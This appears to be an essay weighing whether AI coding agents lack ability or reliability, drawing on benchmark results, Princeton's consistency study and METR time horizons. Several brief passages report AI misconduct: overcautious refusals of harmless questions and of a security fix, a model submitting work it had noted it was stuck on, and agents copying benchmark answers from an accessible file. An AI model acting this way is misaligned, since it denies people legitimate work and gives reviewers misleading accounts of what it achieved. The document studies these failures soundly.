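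Developers also restrict models after training. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that evaluators tested US closed models with their system-level safeguards off, whereas the public versions have them on, so customers may get less hacking ability than the tests measured. Other developers delay releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. These measures could inconvenience a security engineer, but they barely affect routine work like the discount fix.

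### How to tell whether caution is excessive

Caution is excessive if the benefit of relaxing it would outweigh the harm from additional mistakes. Usage records can't settle this, because people choose which tasks to leave unsupervised and presumably pick the safer ones. A company could test it by randomly assigning similar tasks to two groups. In one, a person approves the agent's actions as it works. In the other, the same agent works alone until it submits a pull request. Reviewers then check both groups' work in the same way. If the unsupervised group needs less human time overall, and its work is rejected, reverted or followed by an incident no more often, the approvals were unnecessary. If reviewers spend the saved time repairing bad pull requests, the caution was justified.

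Interruptions allow an easier test. When a user stops an agent, the company could let a copy continue in a sandbox without the user's help. If most copies recovered and produced a correct result, users would be stepping in too early. If most went wrong, the higher interruption rate among experienced users would suggest skill. The company would need to count separately the cases where the user supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known, since trusting the agent more wouldn't have given it that fact.

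Rare disasters are harder to test for. If an unsupervised agent causes a serious outage once in a thousand tasks, a trial of 200 tasks has about an 82% chance of producing none (0.999²⁰⁰). The company would need to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A team that runs a short, clean trial could easily conclude, wrongly, that its caution was excessive.

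## The case that agents still lack ability

Some people doubt that agents are good enough at the job for rare disasters to be the main worry. They think much of what companies call unreliability is a lack of skill. In their view, agents don't notice what nobody told them, don't know the company's systems and don't get better at the job by doing it. If they're right, a company that dropped its checks would mostly release poor work sooner.

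High scores on coding tests don't refute this, because the usual tests come with complete instructions and answers that can be marked automatically. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Several newer tests include some of the messiness of real work.

### Noticing what the instructions leave out

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. The researchers took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half of them software engineering and half database queries. They put three to five flaws in each task's instructions by removing necessary facts, making requests ambiguous or adding contradictions. In one software task, the agent must add a warning for anyone who uses an outdated interface,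 but the instructions don't give the wording or the version number. The agent can't work these out from the code, so it has to ask, using a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague.

Most gaps show up only after work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the data, and 11% when it had the instructions but couldn't explore the data.

The four models in the April 2026 paper solved 75–89% of the tasks within three tries when they had full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. Results were worse on the software half, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85% to 5% and GPT-5.4 from 67% to 1%. The GPT models rarely asked anything and built on wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice a problem, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway.

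Suppose the online shop's issue asks for the discount to survive a reload "where appropriate". An agent takes this to mean always, and writes a test that checks for that behavior. The reviewer sees tidy code and a passing test. A week later, the marketing department finds that customers can use single-use codes repeatedly. A junior engineer could make the same guess, but she might also ask what the phrase meant.

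The test is harsh in that the simulated colleague answers "irrelevant question" to any question that doesn't address a gap, whereas a real colleague would try to help. But it is also lenient, because the agent's instructions mention that a knowledgeable person is available, and because every task has gaps, so the pass rate doesn't measure whether an agent would pester people about issues that are already clear. On the software tasks, between 26% and 57% of the models' questions addressed a real gap.

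### Understanding, testing and restructuring code

*SWE Atlas* (2026), also from Scale AI, has 284 tasks covering the work around a bug fix. In Scale Labs' October 2026 rankings, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, an ordinary coding test with long tasks in open-source software. But the best score for restructuring code on SWE Atlas was GPT-6 Astra's 59%.

One part of SWE Atlas tests agents on questions about how an unfamiliar program works. Nearly a quarter are questions a new engineer would ask on joining a team. Others require a diagnosis, as in an example from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page on this part. A user measuring a website's speed suspects a bug because only the first request shows any connection time, but later requests are simply reusing the connection. For each question, engineers listed about twelve facts that the answer must contain, and an answer that misses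 any of them fails. The best score in December 2026 was 63%.

Entry-level engineers often have to answer questions about how a system behaves. A senior engineer might ask why an online shop sometimes retries a payment twice. If an agent confidently gives a wrong answer, the answer doesn't change any code or cause a test to fail, but the senior engineer may redesign the payment page because of it.

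In another part, the agent has to write missing tests. Scale Labs then deletes the code those tests should cover and reruns them, since a test that still passes wasn't testing that code. The most common failure is leaving out cases. For the discount bug, an agent might test a reload but forget the browser's back button. The best score in November was 67%. These results weaken the case, supported by Luu's experience, for relying on heavy testing instead of reading the code. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may overlook the back button in both.

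The restructuring tasks are the most direct evidence that dropping review would release poor work. They ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does, for example by moving duplicated logic into one shared place. Agents often create the shared version but leave the old one behind. In Scale Labs' launch results, from the first half of 2026, models passed the automated tests on about 65–75% of tasks, but even the stronger ones met all the required standards for structure and tidiness on at most about 55%. At the shop, an agent might leave an old copy of the discount rule in the mobile checkout. The checkout would work at first, but if somebody changed the shared rule a month later, mobile customers would keep getting the old price.

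These scores don't show that a first-year engineer would do better, because the rankings include no people and 60% might be a good result for someone who had never seen the code. Some failures also came from restrictions set by a model's developer rather than from a lack of skill. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 39% on the questions about code, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Scale Labs reports that security filters made Fable 5 refuse harmless questions, and these refusals counted as failures.

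### Judgement and whole projects

METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to verify. They were much weaker on tasks that needed strategic judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard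 to score.

Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth finding out, which first-year engineers seldom have to do. The closest they come in a typical week might be noticing that hardly anyone uses discount codes and suggesting that the team close the issue. Engineers need this judgement much more in their fourth year, so METR's result is more relevant to the senior job than the junior one. OpenAI made a similar distinction in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

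Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the pattern. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Agents may therefore be worst at the work that companies find hardest to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps a person on such a task because it can't check the agent's work or because the agent can't do it.

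The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects, using 240 of them from 23 fields. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. A year later, Opus 5.5 led Scale Labs' ranking with 21%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

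An entry-level engineer's version of such a project could be a small internal page where the sales team creates discount codes. An agent might build the form and the database correctly but add an export button that produces a file nobody can open, and a paying client would reject the result. However, the index is only a loose guide to software jobs because it covers a lot of work besides programming.

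### What only the company knows

Scale AI argues that some context will remain in people's heads or in decisions nobody wrote down, and that no model, however capable, can infer it. Trinh and colleagues go further and conclude that every application will always have a human in the loop.

The premise is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they suggest. A new graduate doesn't know why the shop treats gift cards as payments either, and finds out by asking or overhearing the people who do. Somebody has to answer questions, but that person doesn't necessarily have to read all the code. And much of what a company calls undocumented is probably somewhere in its chat messages and recorded meetings. If an agent could understand these but the company won't let it see them, the obstacle is permission.

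A better version of the argument is that agents may not learn a company's systems as fast as junior engineers do. None of these tests can settle this, because each gives the agent an unfamiliar task and stops when the task ends. An agent that kept good notes about those systems could do better than its scores suggest.

### How long the shortfall might last

The best reply to all this evidence is that it dates quickly.

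| Test | Earlier score | Latest top score found |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | 38% (Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026) | 80% (December 2026) |
| SWE Atlas, understanding code | About 35% (launch, first half of 2026) | 63% (December 2026) |
| SWE Atlas, writing tests | Under 45% (launch, first half of 2026) | 67% (November 2026) |
| SWE Atlas, restructuring code | 49% (launch, first half of 2026) | 59% (October 2026) |
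| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The HiL-Bench figures come from Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, where Muse Wonder 1.0 leads and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved within three tries. Scale Labs earlier gave Opus 4.6 only 24%, so the test or its set-up has probably changed, and only scores from the current ranking are safe to compare. Even within that ranking, GPT-5.4 scores 10% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

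Asking good questions also seems to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks, rewarding it for questions that identified a gap and penalising it for ones that didn't. According to Scale AI, its question-quality score, which combines how many gaps it found with how few questions it wasted, rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, which suggests that what it learned was not specific to databases.

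Some of this progress may be overstated. Two thirds of the HiL-Bench tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations. The ranking also combines software with database work, and in the spring every model did worse on software than on database work. Restructuring scores rose by only ten points, and each score has a margin of error of six or seven points.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, but the failure rate fell by only about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The failure rate matters more to a company that has to inspect every project to find the good ones.

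The index may also understate how well agents would do in a company, where a manager can send work back. Suppose one round of comments would fix half of Fable 5.2's failed projects. Its success rate would then be about 71%, and the unreadable export file would be fixed in an afternoon. But someone has to open the file, find the fault and write the comment. Correction therefore makes up for missing ability by using more of the senior engineer's time, which is scarce according to the reliability view.

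### Is failing to ask a lack of ability?

Trinh and colleagues say the bottleneck on their test is judgement, not capability, since every model could write the code and had a tool for asking questions. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability to include whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, which would support treating poor judgement here as a reliability problem.

GPT-5.4 solved only 1% of the software tasks within three tries, even though it had a colleague available and was told to consult them. The model was effectively unable to do the tasks, rather than able but inconsistent.

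Fable 5.2's 77% score is harder to classify. If the agent always succeeds on the same 77% of tasks, it fails the rest because it lacks ability. But if every try at every task has the same independent chance of success, a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries means about a 39% chance on each try. The agent would then succeed all three times on only 6% of tasks, which would be a serious reliability problem. The score fits either case, and only results from repeated trials could show which is true.

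The distinction helps predict what easier checking would achieve. A reviewer who has only the issue and the code can't see a fact that is missing from both, and the agent's own tests repeat its guess. Faster review like Meta's would therefore do little for the discount that should survive a reload "where appropriate". An agent that was better at asking about missing facts would help immediately, even if review stayed the same. In this respect, failing to ask fits what the lack-of-ability view predicts, whatever people call it.

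In one case, however, a less consistent agent would be easier to supervise. If an agent guesses differently each time, a company could run it five times and compare the results. If three versions kept the discount and two dropped it, the company would see that the issue was unclear. Comparing runs would not reveal this if the agent made the same wrong guess every time.

Even an agent that asked good questions would take up people's time. HiL-Bench tasks have nearly four gaps on average. If half of an agent's questions addressed a gap, as was roughly true of the better models on software tasks in the spring, someone would have to answer about eight questions per task to fill every gap. A junior engineer might ask as many about her first payment bug, but probably fewer about her tenth.

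## Whether reliability improves along with ability

An agent that guesses differently each time it meets an unclear issue may simply need more ability, in which case the inconsistency will go away as models improve. Or inconsistency may be a separate defect that persists in each new model. The reliability view depends on something like the second possibility. If reliability rises with ability, companies can relax their checks as better models come out, and it matters much less whether ability or reliability limits agents today.

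Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving ability doesn't automatically improve reliability, and their study is the most detailed attempt to measure whether it does.

### One average, two very different agents

Agents A and B from the first section both fix 80% of bugs on average, but A always fixes the same ones, while B has an 80% chance on any bug. The Princeton group measures this difference with a score called outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.36.

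An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, corrects this. The corrected formula still gives a perfect score when an agent fails every time, so the score means little without the success rate.

### How the study worked

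The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

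In the paper's tests, agents attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the randomness in how models pick words where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and injected faults such as time-outs. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

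Small flaws in a test can distort measurements of consistency as well as success. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports that agents could at first find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies, and an agent that copies the answer is right every time. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and these repeated failures would have counted as perfect consistency. The group fixed these problems before producing the final results.

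### Older and newer models compared

These are the τ-bench scores for some of the models. Apart from the success rate, each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
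| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The Google figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the others from the dashboard's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

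Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small improvements in reliability, with clear progress in calibration and safety but little in consistency and discrimination. In the table, however, the change in consistency varies by model. GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often than GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent, whereas both of Google's newer models gained 0.13 over the older ones. Google's models also gained about 0.1 on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 did much worse. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench for a broader measure of consistency, which also counts whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.

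These differences depend on very few tasks. The dashboard's τ-bench scores fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts gives that percentage. The consistency scores also fit three runs. If each task was run three times, we can calculate roughly how many tasks each agent always, sometimes and never solved.

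| Model | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 to 15 | 10 | 1 to 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 or 19 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 to 12 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 | 4 | 3 |

A company would probably call the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 a big improvement in reliability, because the number of tasks it could safely give the model rose by about half. But the number of tasks with unpredictable results fell only from six to five, and those tasks went from producing at most a third of GPT-5.2's failures to between 44% and 63% of GPT-5.5's. We would expect this on the reliability view, because a better model stops failing tasks that its predecessor always failed, and the failures that remain are harder to predict. Google's models fit this pattern less well,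 since their unpredictable tasks fell from ten to six and from eight to four. With only 26 tasks, I would not put much weight on either company's results.

Running each task only three times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B would get the same result in all three runs 52% of the time, and it would look perfectly consistent on those tasks.

A model that fails a task every time also counts as consistent, which complicates the comparison. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.80 for outcome consistency and GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, but Haiku succeeded on only 17% of tasks. The Princeton group found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. It suggests that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. That may be true, but some small models may also score well because they fail consistently.

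### Whether agents know when they are wrong

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If an agent is 90% confident on a group of tasks but succeeds on 60% of them, it is off by 30 points and scores 0.70. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

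Calibration rose steeply, from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for this, though they can't confirm it. On τ-bench, higher success rates could also explain the rise. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task, regardless of the outcome, would have scored about 0.31, 0.70 and 0.90 at the three models' success rates. An overconfident agent's calibration improves as it succeeds more often, even if it gets no better at recognizing its mistakes. Success rates don't fully explain GPT-5.5's result on GAIA, where its calibration was also about 0.89 but constant 90% confidence would have scored only 0.73.

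Discrimination is more useful to a company deciding what to review. Suppose the online shop wants its senior engineer to read only the pull requests that the agent has doubts about. The agent's confidence would help her choose if its discrimination matched GPT-5.5's 0.72, but at Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.52 she would do about as well choosing at random. Google's newer models were worse at this than its older ones on both benchmarks, and on GAIA the Flash models fell from 0.77 to 0.57. So an agent can succeed much more often while giving its reviewer less help in finding the failures.

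### Rewording, faults and broken rules

Rewording the instructions hurt newer models less. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its τ-bench success rate when the researchers rephrased the requests, and GPT-5.5 kept all of it. On GAIA, the share kept rose from 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A 12% drop is still inconvenient for a team whose issues are written by a dozen people in different styles.

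Nearly every model handled the injected faults, but the test was easy. One call in five ran into a fault, and the testing software retried each failed call up to three times, with a better chance of recovery each time. By the paper's probabilities, only about 2% of calls would have left the agent with an error to handle (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Safety improved greatly from the weakest model to the recent ones. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did in 6%. But GPT-5.2 was already at 5%, so GPT-5.5's extra ability brought no further gain. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is similar to the discount bug. The judge scored each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, so at least one was of high severity.

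### Enough ability forces consistency

The Princeton paper describes all four of its dimensions as independent of raw capability, but consistency can't be entirely independent, because an agent that almost never fails has very few chances to be inconsistent. The score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's chance of success. For a given average success rate, the overall score is lowest when that chance is the same on every task. At an average of 80%, consistency can be anything from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% and about 0.96 at 99%.

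Rabanser and colleagues anticipate this objection in an appendix. They accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but call the argument "correct at the limit but practically vacuous". They argue that the gap will probably persist because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They add that two models with equal success rates can still differ as agents A and B do, and that a company can work around A's failures much more easily than B's.

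The comparison at equal success rates is a good reason to measure consistency separately. The argument from harder benchmarks is less convincing, because harder benchmarks don't make a company's entry-level work harder. If agents succeed 99% of the time on the kind of bug the company gives to junior engineers, they will be consistent on those bugs, even if they are erratic at research.

High ability doesn't guarantee every kind of reliability, though. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks and always reports 99% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the tasks it failed. A 99% success rate also doesn't limit the damage from those failures, which could be a misspelt label or a double charge to every customer. Someone may therefore have to keep checking the work of an agent that is both able and consistent.

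### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models are close to this limit on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper uses those answers to estimate the model's chance of getting a question right four times out of four. The strictest score is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

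| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | All 16 right in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the strictest score. Kelly and colleagues present this as evidence that high success rates hide unreliability. The results in the middle columns are more favourable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score drops 31 points when it must get a question right every time rather than at least once in four tries, while GPT-6.2 Astra's drops only 0.4. If Astra's errors were random, it would get about 91% of questions right all four times, but it gets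 97.5%. Much like agent A, it fails the same few questions repeatedly. On these questions, at least, consistency does seem to improve with ability.

Most of Astra's remaining drop, from 97.5% to 92.4%, comes from having to answer four different questions. Any four questions would have a similar effect, because small error rates add up. This accumulation of errors matters for a coding agent, whose work involves many small steps, but it isn't the same as giving different answers to one question.

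Kelly and colleagues also argue that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every family of questions at least once. This standard is lenient, since one right answer in 16, to any of a family's four questions, is enough. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like inability. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so the models usually had the general skill and failed on some detail.

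Different companies' models often got the same detail wrong. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but mostly passed the other three. This weakens the suggestion that a company can catch an agent's mistakes by having another developer's model review its work. However, the questions were chosen because they had fooled models, which makes shared failures more likely.

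Reliability also depends on how much computing a customer pays for. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned longer before answering, its strictest score rose from 35% to 68%, while its chance of solving a family at least once barely changed. The benefit was much larger for text than for pictures. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Errors in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers. Coding agents work mostly with text, so the 86% average probably understates their reliability at simple steps, though less so for visual tasks such as checking the layout of a payment page from a screenshot.

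People aren't perfectly reliable on these questions either. Working without tools, they answered 91% correctly when given one question from each family and one try at each, so this figure doesn't measure their consistency over four tries at the same question.

### What would settle the question for software

Neither Princeton benchmark tests software engineering, and the Google questions are single prompts with no tools. A coding agent can run its tests and correct mistakes before anyone sees them, which should make its final results more consistent than its individual steps. But it also works for much longer, which gives it more chances to go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues plan to extend their study to Claude Code and Codex.

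The closest coding result is a scorecard from Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites. In August it listed 12 models, and the best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. By the arithmetic above, a 92% success rate means an outcome consistency of at least 0.71. The total doesn't show whether the five failures were repeated attempts at one hard task or isolated slips on five easier ones. If they were all on one task, the team could keep that task for a person. The scorecard also has an example of sensitivity to wording, in which Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of how the bug report described it.

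A better test would have several generations of agents attempt the same few hundred ordinary issues from companies' backlogs. Each agent would try each issue ten times, with different wording each time. If reliability comes with ability, the tasks that agents solve only sometimes should become rare as success rates approach 100%, as they have on the easy questions. If it doesn't, those tasks should remain about as common while the tasks that agents never solve disappear, as happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

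The agent should also rate its confidence in each pull request before anyone reviews it. If success rises from 80% to 95% and the agent gives low confidence to nearly all of its failures, the company could review a small fraction of the work and catch most of the mistakes. If the agent is equally confident about everything, a reviewer would have to read twenty pull requests on average to find a bad one, up from five at 80% success.

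## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

The number of pull requests a reviewer must read to find a bad one also depends on task length. An agent that almost never fails at a five-minute fix may fail half the time at a task that would take an engineer three days. METR measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer, and its results allow a rough estimate of how long companies would have to wait for agents to become reliable at tasks of a given length.

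### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable human time. An agent attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

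METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results, with task length on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success, and β is how steeply the curve falls. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and it is a smaller fraction when the curve is shallower.

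The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. The people whose work METR times start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who had worked on the payment page for three years would fix the discount bug much faster. The comparison therefore suits a junior engineer's first weeks fairly well, except that METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear definition of success.

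Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They also found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally.

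Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%, about a fifth as long in the original paper. In March, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. Some of that gap may come from the curve METR fits to the results. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the curve allows for almost no such failures, so a handful of them flattens the whole fit. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better.

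The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human completion times used to measure task length are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

These errors affect the estimated pace of improvement much less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but checking this would require data METR has not released.

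### If the chance of failure were constant

A simple formula fits METR's early data fairly well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

success = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here *t* is the task's length and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay version of the paper, suggests that this pattern could arise because a task has many steps and a mistake at any one of them could end the attempt.

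Suppose the discount bug would take an engineer an hour. An agent with a 27-hour half-life would fix it 97.5% of the time, so a team that gave it twenty such bugs a day would get a bad fix about every two days. The same agent would succeed at half of the jobs that would take an engineer 27 hours and a quarter of those that would take 54.

Turning the formula round gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate *p*:

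length = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 8.7 hours, 99% of the time on 23-minute tasks and 99.9% of the time on 2.3-minute tasks. The Princeton group wanted at least 99.9% reliability before leaving an agent unattended on high-stakes work. By that standard, this agent could be left alone only with high-stakes tasks that take a person about two minutes, though it has even odds of finishing a job of three or four working days.

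The formula can also be used to estimate how long improvements in reliability would take. Raising the success rate on an 8.7-hour task from 80% to 99% would require the half-life to grow about 22-fold, to about 600 hours. That is about 4.5 doublings, which would take 16 months at the current pace. Each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would require another tenfold increase, which would take about a year. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that the pace continues and that the formula holds at success rates far from the 50% at which METR's estimates are most direct.

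### What happens if it isn't constant

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now accepts that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better than his formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter most for reliability, so the correction makes agents look less suited to working unsupervised.

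The change came from a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that statisticians use for survival times, the Weibull curve. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. The further κ drops below 1, the more failures bunch at the start. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of what agents cost, lists Hamilton's values as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. In METR's own comparison, this curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's standard curve.

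The table applies several curves to the same 27-hour horizon. The last column shows how long it would take to raise success on a task from 80% to 99% if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

| Curve | Longest task at 80% | At 99% | At 99.9% | Wait from 80% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 16 months |
| Declining, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 18 months |
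| Declining, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 2 seconds | 27 months |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 32 seconds | 19 months |

The curves roughly agree at an 80% success rate but differ enormously at 99.9%, where nobody has measured the actual horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

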